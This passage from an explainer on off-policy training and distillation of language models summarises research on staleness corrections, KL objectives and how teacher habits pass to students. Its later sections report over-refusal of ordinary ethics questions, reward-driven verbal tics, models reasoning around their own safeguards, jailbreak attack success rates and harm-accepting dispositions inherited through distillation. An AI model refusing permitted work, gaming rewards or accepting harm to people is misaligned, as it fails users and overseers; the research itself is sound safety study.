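TETPO's experiments had a similar problem because the engine excluded unlikely tokens but recorded the probabilities from before the exclusion. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratios, and therefore their ESS values, are approximate. Recording which tokens remained at each step, as Reflection did for Beam, would avoid this.

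### Limiting the age of the data

The most direct remedy is to stop using old trajectories. Li and colleagues, who separated generation lag from waiting lag, trained Qwen3-8B with different limits on the maximum lag. Larger limits slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of eight updates.

Strict limits on staleness can leave the machines that generate trajectories or train on them idle. A method called PACE therefore discards finished trajectories only when more are waiting than the trainer needs. If the target is 100 and 150 are waiting, PACE aims to reject a third of them, and it smooths this rate over time.

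Rejecting the oldest trajectories could bias training toward easy problems, since hard problems tend to need longer answers, which age more during generation. PACE addresses this by checking how much an updated policy's probabilities differ from the recorded ones on the text already written. If they differ little, the time spent generating counts less toward the trajectory's age, but time spent waiting always counts in full.

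| Training method | Maths without tools, Qwen3-8B | Maths with tools, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no age filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| PACE, ranked by age alone | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE, adjusted for policy change | 41.3% | 47.9% |

These are averages over six benchmarks, at the best checkpoint within 300 updates. In a timing test on six GPUs, an update took 97.0 seconds with synchronous training, 26.2 with unfiltered asynchronous training and 28.2 with PACE. Age control kept most of the speed gain while recovering the lost accuracy. However, it leaves some finished answers unused, which matters little if the trainer couldn't have processed them anyway but a lot if rollouts are scarce.

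PACE doesn't replace importance weighting. Its runs still used GRPO's clipped ratios, and the comparison with M2PO covers only short lags, while M2PO can tolerate a lag of 256 updates in some setups. Fresh data also still matters when corrections are used. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), increasing the number of updates per batch of rollouts from 4 to 16 lowered average accuracy for GRPO, GSPO and a third method. A further correction improved the results at every number of updates tested, but accuracy still fell as the data got older.

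When rollouts arrive faster than the trainer can use them, a sensible first step is to discard the stalest and use weights to correct for the remaining mismatch. Stronger corrections are more useful when fresh trajectories take so much compute to generate that discarding them is impractical.

### What the tests leave out

The main tests of these methods measure training reward and accuracy, almost entirely on maths problems, but models with the same reward can behave very differently. In Fakoor and colleagues' clipping experiment, P3O and GRPO with a range of ±0.6 had nearly identical final rewards, 0.510 and 0.514. But on three sets of competition problems, every P3O answer reached the length limit, whether that was 4,096 or 16,384 tokens, while GRPO's answers averaged between about 1,400 and 2,200 tokens.

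Both models had also lost ability that the training reward didn't measure. Training limited answers to 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 16,384, the untrained model solved 37.1% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 16.5% for P3O and 20.2% for GRPO. These were single runs on fresh data, so they don't isolate an effect of staleness or show that P3O generally causes long answers.

The corrections could also affect how quickly training removes a new bad habit. Suppose the learner has become 20 times as likely as the old policy to write a kind of bad answer, and the grader gives that answer a negative advantage. The exact weight is 20, so a cap of 2 applies only a tenth of the penalty. PPO's clipping would keep the full weight on a token with that ratio and a negative advantage. If the grader mistakenly rewards the habit, the cap of 2 slows its growth. The experiments above don't test either case,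 and matching on-policy accuracy on maths problems doesn't show that a correction leaves the model's other behavior unchanged.

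## What changes when the trajectories come from another model?

Corrections for stale data work only if the old policy is fairly close to the learner. Another model's text is usually so far from what the learner would write that exact importance weights would be useless, so developers give every example a weight of one. This doesn't bring back the variance problem, because it changes the objective from raising the learner's expected reward to imitating the other model.

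In the two-answer example, data from a policy that wrote the right answer, A, only 20% of the time pulled the learner toward that policy. That pull was unwanted in RL, but it is the whole objective of fine-tuning on a teacher's text, where it continues until the student writes A as often as the teacher does. The teacher's text is sampled from the distribution the student should match, so 1,000 independent examples have an effective sample size of 1,000. Reward matters only if the developer filters the text. For example, if the developer keeps only right answers, the student's target becomes writing A every time.

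Many developers train models on trajectories from another model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) summarizes two cases from the developers' own reports. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from its R1 model, without RL. Alibaba also skipped RL for Qwen3-8B, which acquired its reasoning ability from a 235-billion-parameter teacher.

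### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Write p for the student, q for the teacher, and s_t for the prompt plus the text before token t. Fine-tuning on teacher text minimizes

L = −E_{y∼q} Σ_t log p(y_t | s_t)

where the teacher writes y. If the developer also has the teacher's probabilities, the student can match the full next-token distribution at each point in the same text:

L = E_{y∼q} Σ_t KL(q(·|s_t) ‖ p(·|s_t))

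Training on the teacher's written examples and matching its full token distribution give the same average gradient. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, each written example contains only one of those tokens, while the full distribution includes both probabilities. Matching distributions is therefore less noisy, but in its simple form it requires the teacher and student to share a token vocabulary.

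In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it:

L = E_{y∼p} Σ_t KL(p(·|s_t) ‖ q(·|s_t))

The training software treats the student's text as fixed when it computes the gradient. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to compare the policies: over the whole vocabulary, over the student's most likely tokens, or only on the token the student wrote. The last takes the least compute and is the most common.

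Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* implements that version with ordinary RL software. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its probability q for every token in one pass, and each token's advantage is log q − log p, where p is the student's probability. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the advantage is −2.3 if the teacher gave it 0.05 and +0.6 if the teacher gave it 0.9. The software still applies importance weights, but they compare two copies of the student, so they can stay close to 1.

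In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

### Which mistakes each divergence punishes

Forward KL, KL(q‖p), averages over tokens sampled from the teacher q, so it penalizes the student p for giving low probability to tokens the teacher often writes. Reverse KL, KL(p‖q), averages over tokens sampled from the student, so it penalizes the student for writing tokens the teacher rarely would. For example, if the teacher splits its probability between tokens A and B and almost never writes C, forward KL heavily penalizes a student that almost never writes B, and reverse KL heavily penalizes one that often writes C.

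| | A | B | C | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Student that commits to A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Student that spreads evenly | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that writes both A and B, even though it also writes C a third of the time, while reverse KL is lower for the student that no longer writes B.

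*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives the gradient for each token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. For forward KL, the gradient is p − q, where p and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities, so it always lies between −1 and 1. For reverse KL, it is p × (log(p/q) − KL(p‖q)). With two tokens, if the student gives one a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the forward gradient is −0.499 and the reverse gradient is about −0.007. Reverse KL therefore does little to make the student write a token it almost never writes, even when the teacher often writes it. It can also produce very large gradients when the student often writes a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability.

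This is one reason to fine-tune on teacher text before on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab explains that fine-tuning makes it possible for the student to generate new tokens, and reverse KL then selects among them.

### How errors compound

A student model that learns only from a teacher's text is trained only on situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it may end up in a situation it wasn't trained to handle.

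*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents a classic bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If the student's choices differ from the teacher's with probability ε in the situations the teacher encounters, and each of T steps has a cost between 0 and 1, then the student's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. This bound is tight up to a constant factor.

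For instance, suppose a student errs on 0.1% of steps and never recovers, so it loses every step from its first error onward. On average, it loses about 4.9 steps out of 100 and about 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If it lost only one step per error, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

The better bound is uTε. It requires the student's error rate to be ε in the situations the student encounters, and u is the most loss that one wrong choice can add if the teacher takes over afterward. The proof replaces the teacher with the student one step at a time, and each replacement adds at most uε. If the teacher can recover quickly, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

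The DAgger algorithm lets the student act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation, adds those answers to the dataset, and retrains. In one test, it trained a program to steer in a racing game. On-policy distillation applies much the same idea to text.

However, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that fine-tuning on an expert's trajectories can avoid the quadratic penalty, and any other explicit dependence on length, under three conditions. The student must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, it must learn with the log loss that language models already use, and the total reward must stay within a fixed range, as it does when a grader gives one mark per answer. The log loss fits the probability of the whole trajectory, so more data reduces the chance that the student departs from the expert anywhere in it. Under these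 conditions, querying the expert on the student's own trajectories gives no general improvement.

A small student usually can't represent a large teacher exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that the dependence on length returns in that case. Even when the best possible student has a small error, ordinary next-token training can produce a student whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the length. They prove that no method based on adding up per-token losses can avoid this in general, even if it queries the teacher on the student's own text. On-policy distillation may help in practice, but there is no theoretical guarantee that it solves the problem.

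### Does it matter who writes the text?

Most comparisons change the loss and the source of the text together. Piskorz and colleagues varied the two separately, along with the learning rate. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into a 1-billion-parameter one, and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models into a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown. Each main run lasted 150 updates, with three random seeds per configuration.

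Averaged over the three tasks, the best Llama students reached 72% accuracy when they wrote the text and 73% when the teacher wrote it. With forward KL, average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every configuration. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%. The medical task shows the pattern most clearly:

| Who wrote the text | Forward KL, low learning rate | Forward KL, high rate | Reverse KL, low rate | Reverse KL, high rate |
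|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 67.0% | 55.7% | 69.3% | 59.3% |
| Teacher | 68.2% | 62.8% | 5.7% | 46.0% |

The source of the text mattered little with forward KL but a great deal with reverse KL. Reverse KL probably worked so badly on the teacher's text because its gradient is tiny on tokens the student rarely generates, though the 5.7% result varied widely across seeds.

On a harder version of Countdown, with four numbers instead of three, students trained on their own text had 10–15% higher accuracy under both losses. The source of the text also affected how much of the teacher's style the students picked up, which accuracy doesn't measure.

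The main weakness of this study is that the teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little chance to compound. In a follow-up on maths problems, where teacher answers averaged 622 tokens, student-written text with reverse KL did give the best result, raising accuracy from 53.1% to 59.0%. But the team ran each configuration only once and chose each run's best checkpoint using the same test on which it reported results.

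Evidence from longer reasoning tasks favors on-policy distillation more strongly, but it isolates the cause less well. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the Qwen3 technical report for a model that had already been fine-tuned on teacher outputs and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised that score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 GPU hours.

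In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 teacher answers, which brought its score to 60%. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The lab estimates that continuing to fine-tune on teacher answers instead would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. However, this estimate extrapolates the fine-tuning curve to 2 million prompts. The two methods also used different teachers, with QwQ-32B writing the fine-tuning data and Qwen3-8B scoring the student's text.

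The student's text doesn't have to be regenerated during training. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that generate new student text throughout training with one that generates it once, stores it with the teacher's scores, and reuses both. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, the stored version scored 66.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 65.4% for the standard online version and 57.1% for supervised fine-tuning. On code, neither the stored nor the online version was consistently better.

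### Teachers that make mistakes

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text copies its errors too. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this with a good expert whose choice at each step is replaced by noise with some probability. If 2% of tokens are wrong, about 13% of 100-token answers are free of errors, but only about two in a billion 1,000-token answers are. They prove that the number of examples needed to learn to match the clean expert from such text can grow exponentially with length.

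If the student writes the text and queries the same noisy expert at each step, the requirement grows only polynomially, because the expert's earlier errors no longer affect the situations in which the student learns. The general result assumes that the student's training method has access to the noise distribution, though a version for deterministic experts doesn't. On GSM8K, on-policy methods clearly beat fine-tuning on text when the teacher was made noisy by raising its sampling temperature to 4. At a temperature of 1, on-policy methods were competitive with fine-tuning.

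A teacher can be useful even on problems it fails to solve. Yang and colleagues gave a student's two candidate teachers one attempt at each maths problem. They then ran on-policy distillation on 7,000 problems that both teachers had failed and on 7,000 that both had solved. The table shows the percentage-point change in average accuracy on six other sets of problems.

| Student | Teacher | Both teachers had failed | Both teachers had solved |
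|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The two successful teachers had received extra RL training and were smaller than the unsuccessful ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the students learned a general way of reasoning, including when to keep several continuations open, rather than the answers to particular problems. If so, removing the problems a teacher gets wrong does little to control what the student learns from the teacher's scores.

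Discarding those problems can also waste useful data. Ai and colleagues first trained the student only on problems the teacher had solved, then checked which stored answers to the other problems the student had become more likely to produce. They gave those answers more weight in a second training run. This raised the 4-billion-parameter student's AIME 2024 score from 66.4% to 69.1%. The process took about 22 GPU hours, compared with 36 to 48 for typical online methods.

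With several teachers, the loss determines how much damage a bad teacher can do. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) proves that forward KL leads to a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities, while reverse KL leads to a normalized geometric mean.

| Second teacher's probability for the right answer | Student's probability, forward KL | Student's probability, reverse KL |
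|---|---|---|
| 50% (uninformative) | 74.5% | 91% |
| 0.01% (confidently wrong) | 49.5% | 9% |

Under reverse KL, a teacher with no preference has little effect on the student, but a confidently wrong teacher has nearly a veto. Di and colleagues note that the student's starting policy can act as a second teacher if training penalizes moving away from it, so the result can apply even with only one outside teacher.

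### Adding a teacher to reinforcement learning

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. One remedy is to add a teacher's correct answer to the group. With four failed attempts and one correct teacher answer, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the teacher's answer gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5.

The exact importance weight of a long teacher answer is usually so close to zero that the answer drops out of the update. Per-token weights keep the answer but suppress the parts that are new to the student. A token with a probability of 0.9 under the teacher and 0.01 under the student gets a weight of 0.011, while a token with a probability near 1 under both gets a weight near 1.

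Setting the weights to one brings the new tokens back into the update. That part of the update is then ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, at twice the usual strength. The grader determines whether the answer counts as a success, but training makes everything in a successful answer more likely.

Another way to combine the two is to let the student write everything and add the teacher's scores to the reward. This method needs no weights between student and teacher. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that the Miles training framework supports it. If training maximizes E[R] − β KL(p‖q), the best policy is proportional to q × exp(R/β), so β determines how far the reward can move the student away from the teacher. If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, the best student gives it about 40% when β is 1 and 97% when β is 0.2. The experiment LMSYS reports used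 only the teacher's scores, so it doesn't test the combination.

Developers can also run RL after distillation. When Piskorz and colleagues did this on the four-number version of Countdown, the strongest sustained results came from students that had learned from teacher-written text, even though they started RL with almost no successes. Students distilled with reverse KL at the low learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed, so the early advantage of student-written text didn't reliably last.

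### Does training on a teacher's text cause more forgetting?

Fine-tuning on one task often makes a model worse at others. Several 2025 studies found that RL does this less than supervised fine-tuning, and Di and colleagues summarize two of the explanations. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy RL tends to find solutions close to the starting policy. Chen and colleagues emphasize the on-policy data itself and RL's tendency to concentrate on a few good answers.

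RL and fine-tuning also differ in their loss, feedback and often learning rate. When Piskorz and colleagues held these fixed, the source of the text had little effect. At the low learning rate, average performance on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whoever wrote the text. At a learning rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer comparison on Countdown, students trained on teacher-written text forgot slightly less in nearly every case.

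In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show that a student can forget a lot while training only on its own text. They trained Qwen base models on maths with fine-tuning or RL, then used each trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The table shows changes in Qwen3-8B's accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over two runs.

| Training | Maths | Other abilities |
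|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on fixed solutions | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| RL | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| On-policy distillation from the fine-tuned model | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| On-policy distillation from the RL-trained model | +14.2 | +0.8 |

The two distillation runs differed only in the teacher. In both, the student started from the same weights and generated all the training text. The student of the fine-tuned teacher lost more general ability than the teacher itself had lost. On the three other models in the main results, the student of the fine-tuned teacher forgot less than its teacher but also learned less maths. It always forgot more than the student of the RL-trained teacher.

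A more capable teacher didn't prevent forgetting either. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from the stronger Qwen3-8B base model, it lost 1.9 points on maths and 2.7 on other abilities. When it learned from an RL-trained version of itself, it gained 6.2 points on maths and lost only 0.2 on other abilities. Across methods, forgetting correlated more consistently with how much the student's predictions changed on unrelated tasks than with how much they changed on maths.

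The source of the training text may matter more when the text is meant to preserve a model's existing behavior. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents and mixed in general chat examples to limit the damage to its chat abilities. Chat examples with answers written by Qwen3-8B itself preserved those abilities better than examples with answers written by the larger Qwen3-32B.

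## Which visible habits come across with another policy's outputs?

Fine-tuning on another policy's text makes everything in that text more likely, including habits unrelated to the task. A reader could notice some of these in the data, at least after learning what to look for.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

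OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as common there as in other responses. The instructions explain only part of this difference, because OpenAI had also trained the personality with a separate reward. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

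The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so OpenAI tracked the two words during RL with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The measured spread was from one context to another within a single model, which was learning from its own attempts rather than another policy's data.

Part of OpenAI's explanation also involves reused text. Some rewarded answers contained the tic, and model-written answers like these later went into fine-tuning data, which would have made the next model more likely to produce it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did.

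This fits the idea that reuse amplified the habit, but OpenAI did not test that idea. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause, so its RL may still have included the faulty reward. OpenAI also doesn't report what share of the fine-tuning examples contained the creature words, or how that compares with ordinary text. It removed the reward and filtered the data together, so we can't tell from the result how much each change mattered. A better test would give two copies of a model the same RL, but remove the examples containing the creature words from one copy's fine-tuning data and an equal number of random examples from the other's.

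A word search is enough to find mentions of goblins in a model's outputs once somebody suspects they are there. Before anyone suspected them, no evaluation score had dropped and no single mention had looked like a problem.

### A teacher with instructions to speak Spanish

Piskorz and colleagues ran a more controlled test of whether style transfers, as part of their experiments on which model writes the text in distillation. They gave a 3-billion-parameter teacher a correct worked answer to each science question and an instruction to reason only in Spanish. The 1.5-billion-parameter student received only the question. After training, GPT-5 classified 1,000 of each student's answers as Spanish or not. Four fifths of these answers were to questions outside the training set.

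Students that trained on the teacher's text switched almost completely to Spanish, whichever loss they used. Students that trained on their own text with forward KL also switched. Only students that trained on their own text with reverse KL still answered mostly in English.

The student probably keeps opening in English because reverse KL only weakly pushes it toward words it almost never writes. Once an answer has begun in English, the teacher can still give a high probability to an English continuation, so the student can match the teacher without changing language.

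When the student trains on teacher-written text, most of that training takes place partway through Spanish answers. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this biases the student toward the teacher's style even under reverse KL, though they don't work out how. They ran each configuration only once, but the differences between near-complete transfer and almost none are probably too large to be noise.

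Whether training on the student's own text protects it from a teacher's habit probably depends on the habit. A teacher instructed to answer in another language can still continue an English answer in English, so its scores may not push the student toward the other language. But if the teacher had a habit that showed up however an answer began, its scores would favor that habit on the student's text too.

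### Did the student copy the teacher or lose its own training?

If a student starts speaking Spanish, it must have learned this from its teacher's text or scores. A drop in safety is harder to trace to the teacher, because the student may have lost the effects of its own earlier safety training.

*Inheritance* means that the student has copied the teacher's habit. *Erosion* means that training on new text has weakened what the student learned earlier, whatever the teacher's habits are. Using a better teacher would fix inheritance but might not reduce erosion.

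*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after training on harmless reasoning problems, models reasoned their way around their own safety guardrails without any adversarial prompt. The paper attributes this to a general increase in compliance and to reasoning that plays down the harm in a request. A small amount of safety reasoning data largely corrected the problem. Although this looks like erosion of the models' existing safety behavior, they could also have inherited the habit from a teacher, because a teacher's answers to harmless questions can affect how a student behaves in dangerous situations.

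### DeepSeek-R1's students

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared six students of DeepSeek-R1 with the models they took to be the students' starting points. They gave the models multiple-choice questions about risky content in Chinese, and also asked them risky questions directly to measure how often the answers were harmful.

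| Student | Risk identification, before → after | Discrimination questions only, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 50.7% → 38.3% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 61.5% → 36.1% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 66.7% → 64.8% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 83.5% → 64.8% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 73.5% → 57.0% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
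| Llama 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 76.5% → 62.2% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Four of the six students became worse at identifying risks overall, and all six became worse at identifying discrimination. But four also gave fewer harmful answers. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved at identifying risks because the distillation data contained a lot of Chinese, which its original training had lacked. If so, the improvement came from better Chinese and is little evidence about safety training.

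*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly mixed pattern in English when comparing the group averages of distilled reasoning models and ordinary instruction-tuned models.

| Behavior | Instruction-tuned models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions that encourage bias in general | 1.8% | 8.8% |
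| Leaks of personal data, after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Leaks of personal data, after examples of disclosing | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Refusals to judge ordinary ethical scenarios | 0.5% | 32.0% |

The distilled models stereotyped more but leaked less, so a loss of safety training doesn't by itself explain the results. They refused more of the privacy requests, which helps explain the drop in leaks, but they hadn't become more cautious in general. On questions about events after their training data ended, where declining to answer is often sensible, they refused 8.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the instruction-tuned models.

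Students could have inherited a mixture of gains and losses from R1 if R1 had the same strengths and weaknesses. To check this, researchers would need R1's scores on the same tests, and students with the same starting weights that had learned from a different teacher. Neither comparison includes such students.

The studies also use different "before" models for the smallest R1 student. Zhang, Lei and colleagues use Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, while Kini and colleagues use Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. DeepSeek can have trained the student from at most one of these. If DeepSeek started from a version without instruction tuning, the student had little safety training to lose, and the apparent decline would be a difference between two related models.

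Kini and colleagues propose that behavior gets worse as a model moves further from its instruction-tuned counterpart. Their figures support this only loosely. On prompts designed to elicit toxic language, with neutral instructions, the smallest model distilled from R1 was about 357 nats per response from its counterpart, and a model trained with RL was about 346 nats from its own. Yet average toxicity rose from 17.7% to only 20.3% in the distilled group, compared with 31.4% in the RL group. This comparison is rough because the distances come from single models and the toxicity scores are group averages. Kini and colleagues describe the distance as a diagnostic, not as evidence of cause.

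### Hesitation that passed a safety filter

Changing the teacher's text while keeping the student and the amount of data fixed gives better evidence. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, did this with text meant to make models safer.

Researchers combined 200 harmful questions with 20 *jailbreak* templates, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and had DeepSeek-R1 respond. They kept only the responses in which a safety classifier judged both the reasoning and the final answer safe. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 on 1,000 of these responses, plus 100 harmless examples. The success rate of one strong attack, which repeatedly rewrites its prompt in response to the model's answers, fell only from 66% to 54%.

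To find out why the improvement was so small, the team looked for risky patterns in R1's reasoning:

- The reasoning never recognizes that the request is harmful.
- It considers fulfilling the harmful request itself.
- It rejects the harmful request but hesitates over the harmless-looking framing, such as a character the prompt asks the model to play.
- It adds harmful details while discussing the request.
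- It concludes that the model should refuse, but the answer complies anyway.

The filter removed much of this, but the share of responses that hesitate over the framing rose from 33% to 66%. A filter can raise this share just by removing other responses. For example, if 33 of 100 responses hesitate and the filter removes 50 of the others, 33 of the remaining 50 hesitate. Each hesitant response is safe when judged alone, because the model still rejects the harmful request.

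The team then trained students on three sets of 250 responses. Removing every risky pattern except the hesitation didn't improve safety compared with the filtered data. Removing the hesitation as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%. The student and the number of examples were the same, so general degradation from fine-tuning can't easily explain the difference. The content of the teacher's reasoning mattered, which supports the idea that students inherit the teacher's habits. However, the test measured attack success, so it doesn't directly show that the students had learned to hesitate.

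Only 6.6% of R1's original responses had none of the risky patterns, so cleaning the data this thoroughly would have discarded most of it. Instead, the team prompted R1 to assess risks first and refuse harmful requests immediately, without considering other ways to help. The strong attack then succeeded 13% of the time on average across four students trained on the resulting responses, compared with 63% for students trained on R1's ordinary responses.

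The prompt had a larger effect than the choice of teacher. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the average success rate across direct questions and two kinds of attack was 38.0% with R1's ordinary responses and 30.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. With the new prompt, it was 6.7% for R1 and 14.7% for Gemini. A model's name therefore poorly describes the policy that generated the data. The improvement came with more refusals of harmless questions, which rose from 2.7% to 6.7% with R1 as the teacher.

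### Safe refusals that made students less safe

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three student models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. This teacher was much safer than R1. On a separate multilingual test, attacks on o1-mini succeeded only 3.1% of the time.

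| Student | Attack success before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama wasn't statistically significant, but the other two were. The result for Gemma was similar when the team trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set.

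The three students' rates of unsafe answers did not all move toward their teacher's 3.1%, so the students were not just copying how often it gave such answers. Erosion of their earlier training is a natural alternative explanation, and the maths results support it. Accuracy on grade-school word problems fell by 5 to 8 points, even though the training data had nothing to do with maths.

But the last column of the table shows that the content of the responses probably mattered too. A judge model classified 57% of o1-mini's responses as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" responses, which discuss a sensitive topic without becoming unsafe. When trained without the boundary responses, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, and Gemma's safety fell less than half as much as it had with them. Maths accuracy still fell by similar amounts. So fine-tuning on refusals of any kind seems to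 reduce maths accuracy, while the loss in safety seems to depend on the type of refusal.

One possible explanation is that the students learned only part of the teacher's behavior. Discussing a dangerous topic without giving dangerous help takes skill, and a 2-billion-parameter model may learn to discuss the topic without learning what help to withhold. Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer related hypotheses, including that distillation amplifies small weaknesses in the teacher, but their experiments don't distinguish between them.

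Dropping the boundary responses also removed a large part of the training data, and training on less data could itself have caused less damage. Training on a random sample of o1-mini's responses, the same size as the filtered dataset, would test this.

### Changing only the teacher's disposition

The most direct way to separate inheritance from erosion is to change only the teacher's habit and keep the student, the questions and the training procedure fixed. Tang and Yen (2026) did this in *Imprinting* with three versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3: the original and two that they trained on the same 22 scenarios in opposite directions. One became more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and the other became less willing. Neither trained version changed significantly in general ability or in its response to openly harmful requests.

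All three teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and used only the correct answers. The data contained no refusals or harmful requests. The table shows how often each model avoided harm in workplace scenarios where doing so hurt operational performance.

| Model | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
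|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 50.6% | 24.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

Erosion can't easily explain this pattern, since students of all three teachers had the same kind of training on the same questions. The difference must come from the teachers' dispositions. But when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with versions of a Mistral teacher, inheritance was weaker, and the Granite students barely differed from one another.

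Another experiment shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. In it, a different model paraphrased the teachers' answers before the students trained on them. The next table shows the percentage-point change in harm avoidance, relative to the untrained student, for two of the combinations.

| Student and paraphrasing model | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
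|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-8B, paraphrased by Qwen2.5-7B | +18.4 | +7.3 | +29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrased by Ministral-8B | −14.5 | −27.4 | −10.1 |

The Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher was 7 points safer after distillation than before, but 11 points less safe than the student of the original teacher. Someone who tested only the harm-accepting teacher's student would see the improvement and miss the gap. In the other row, the harm-avoiding teacher's student lost 10 points but still did better than the original teacher's student.

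The original teacher's column shows the change that doesn't depend on the altered dispositions. This change combines erosion with the habits of the original teacher and of the model that paraphrased the answers. Training the student on its own answers wouldn't isolate erosion either, because the pushes toward different answers would initially cancel on average.

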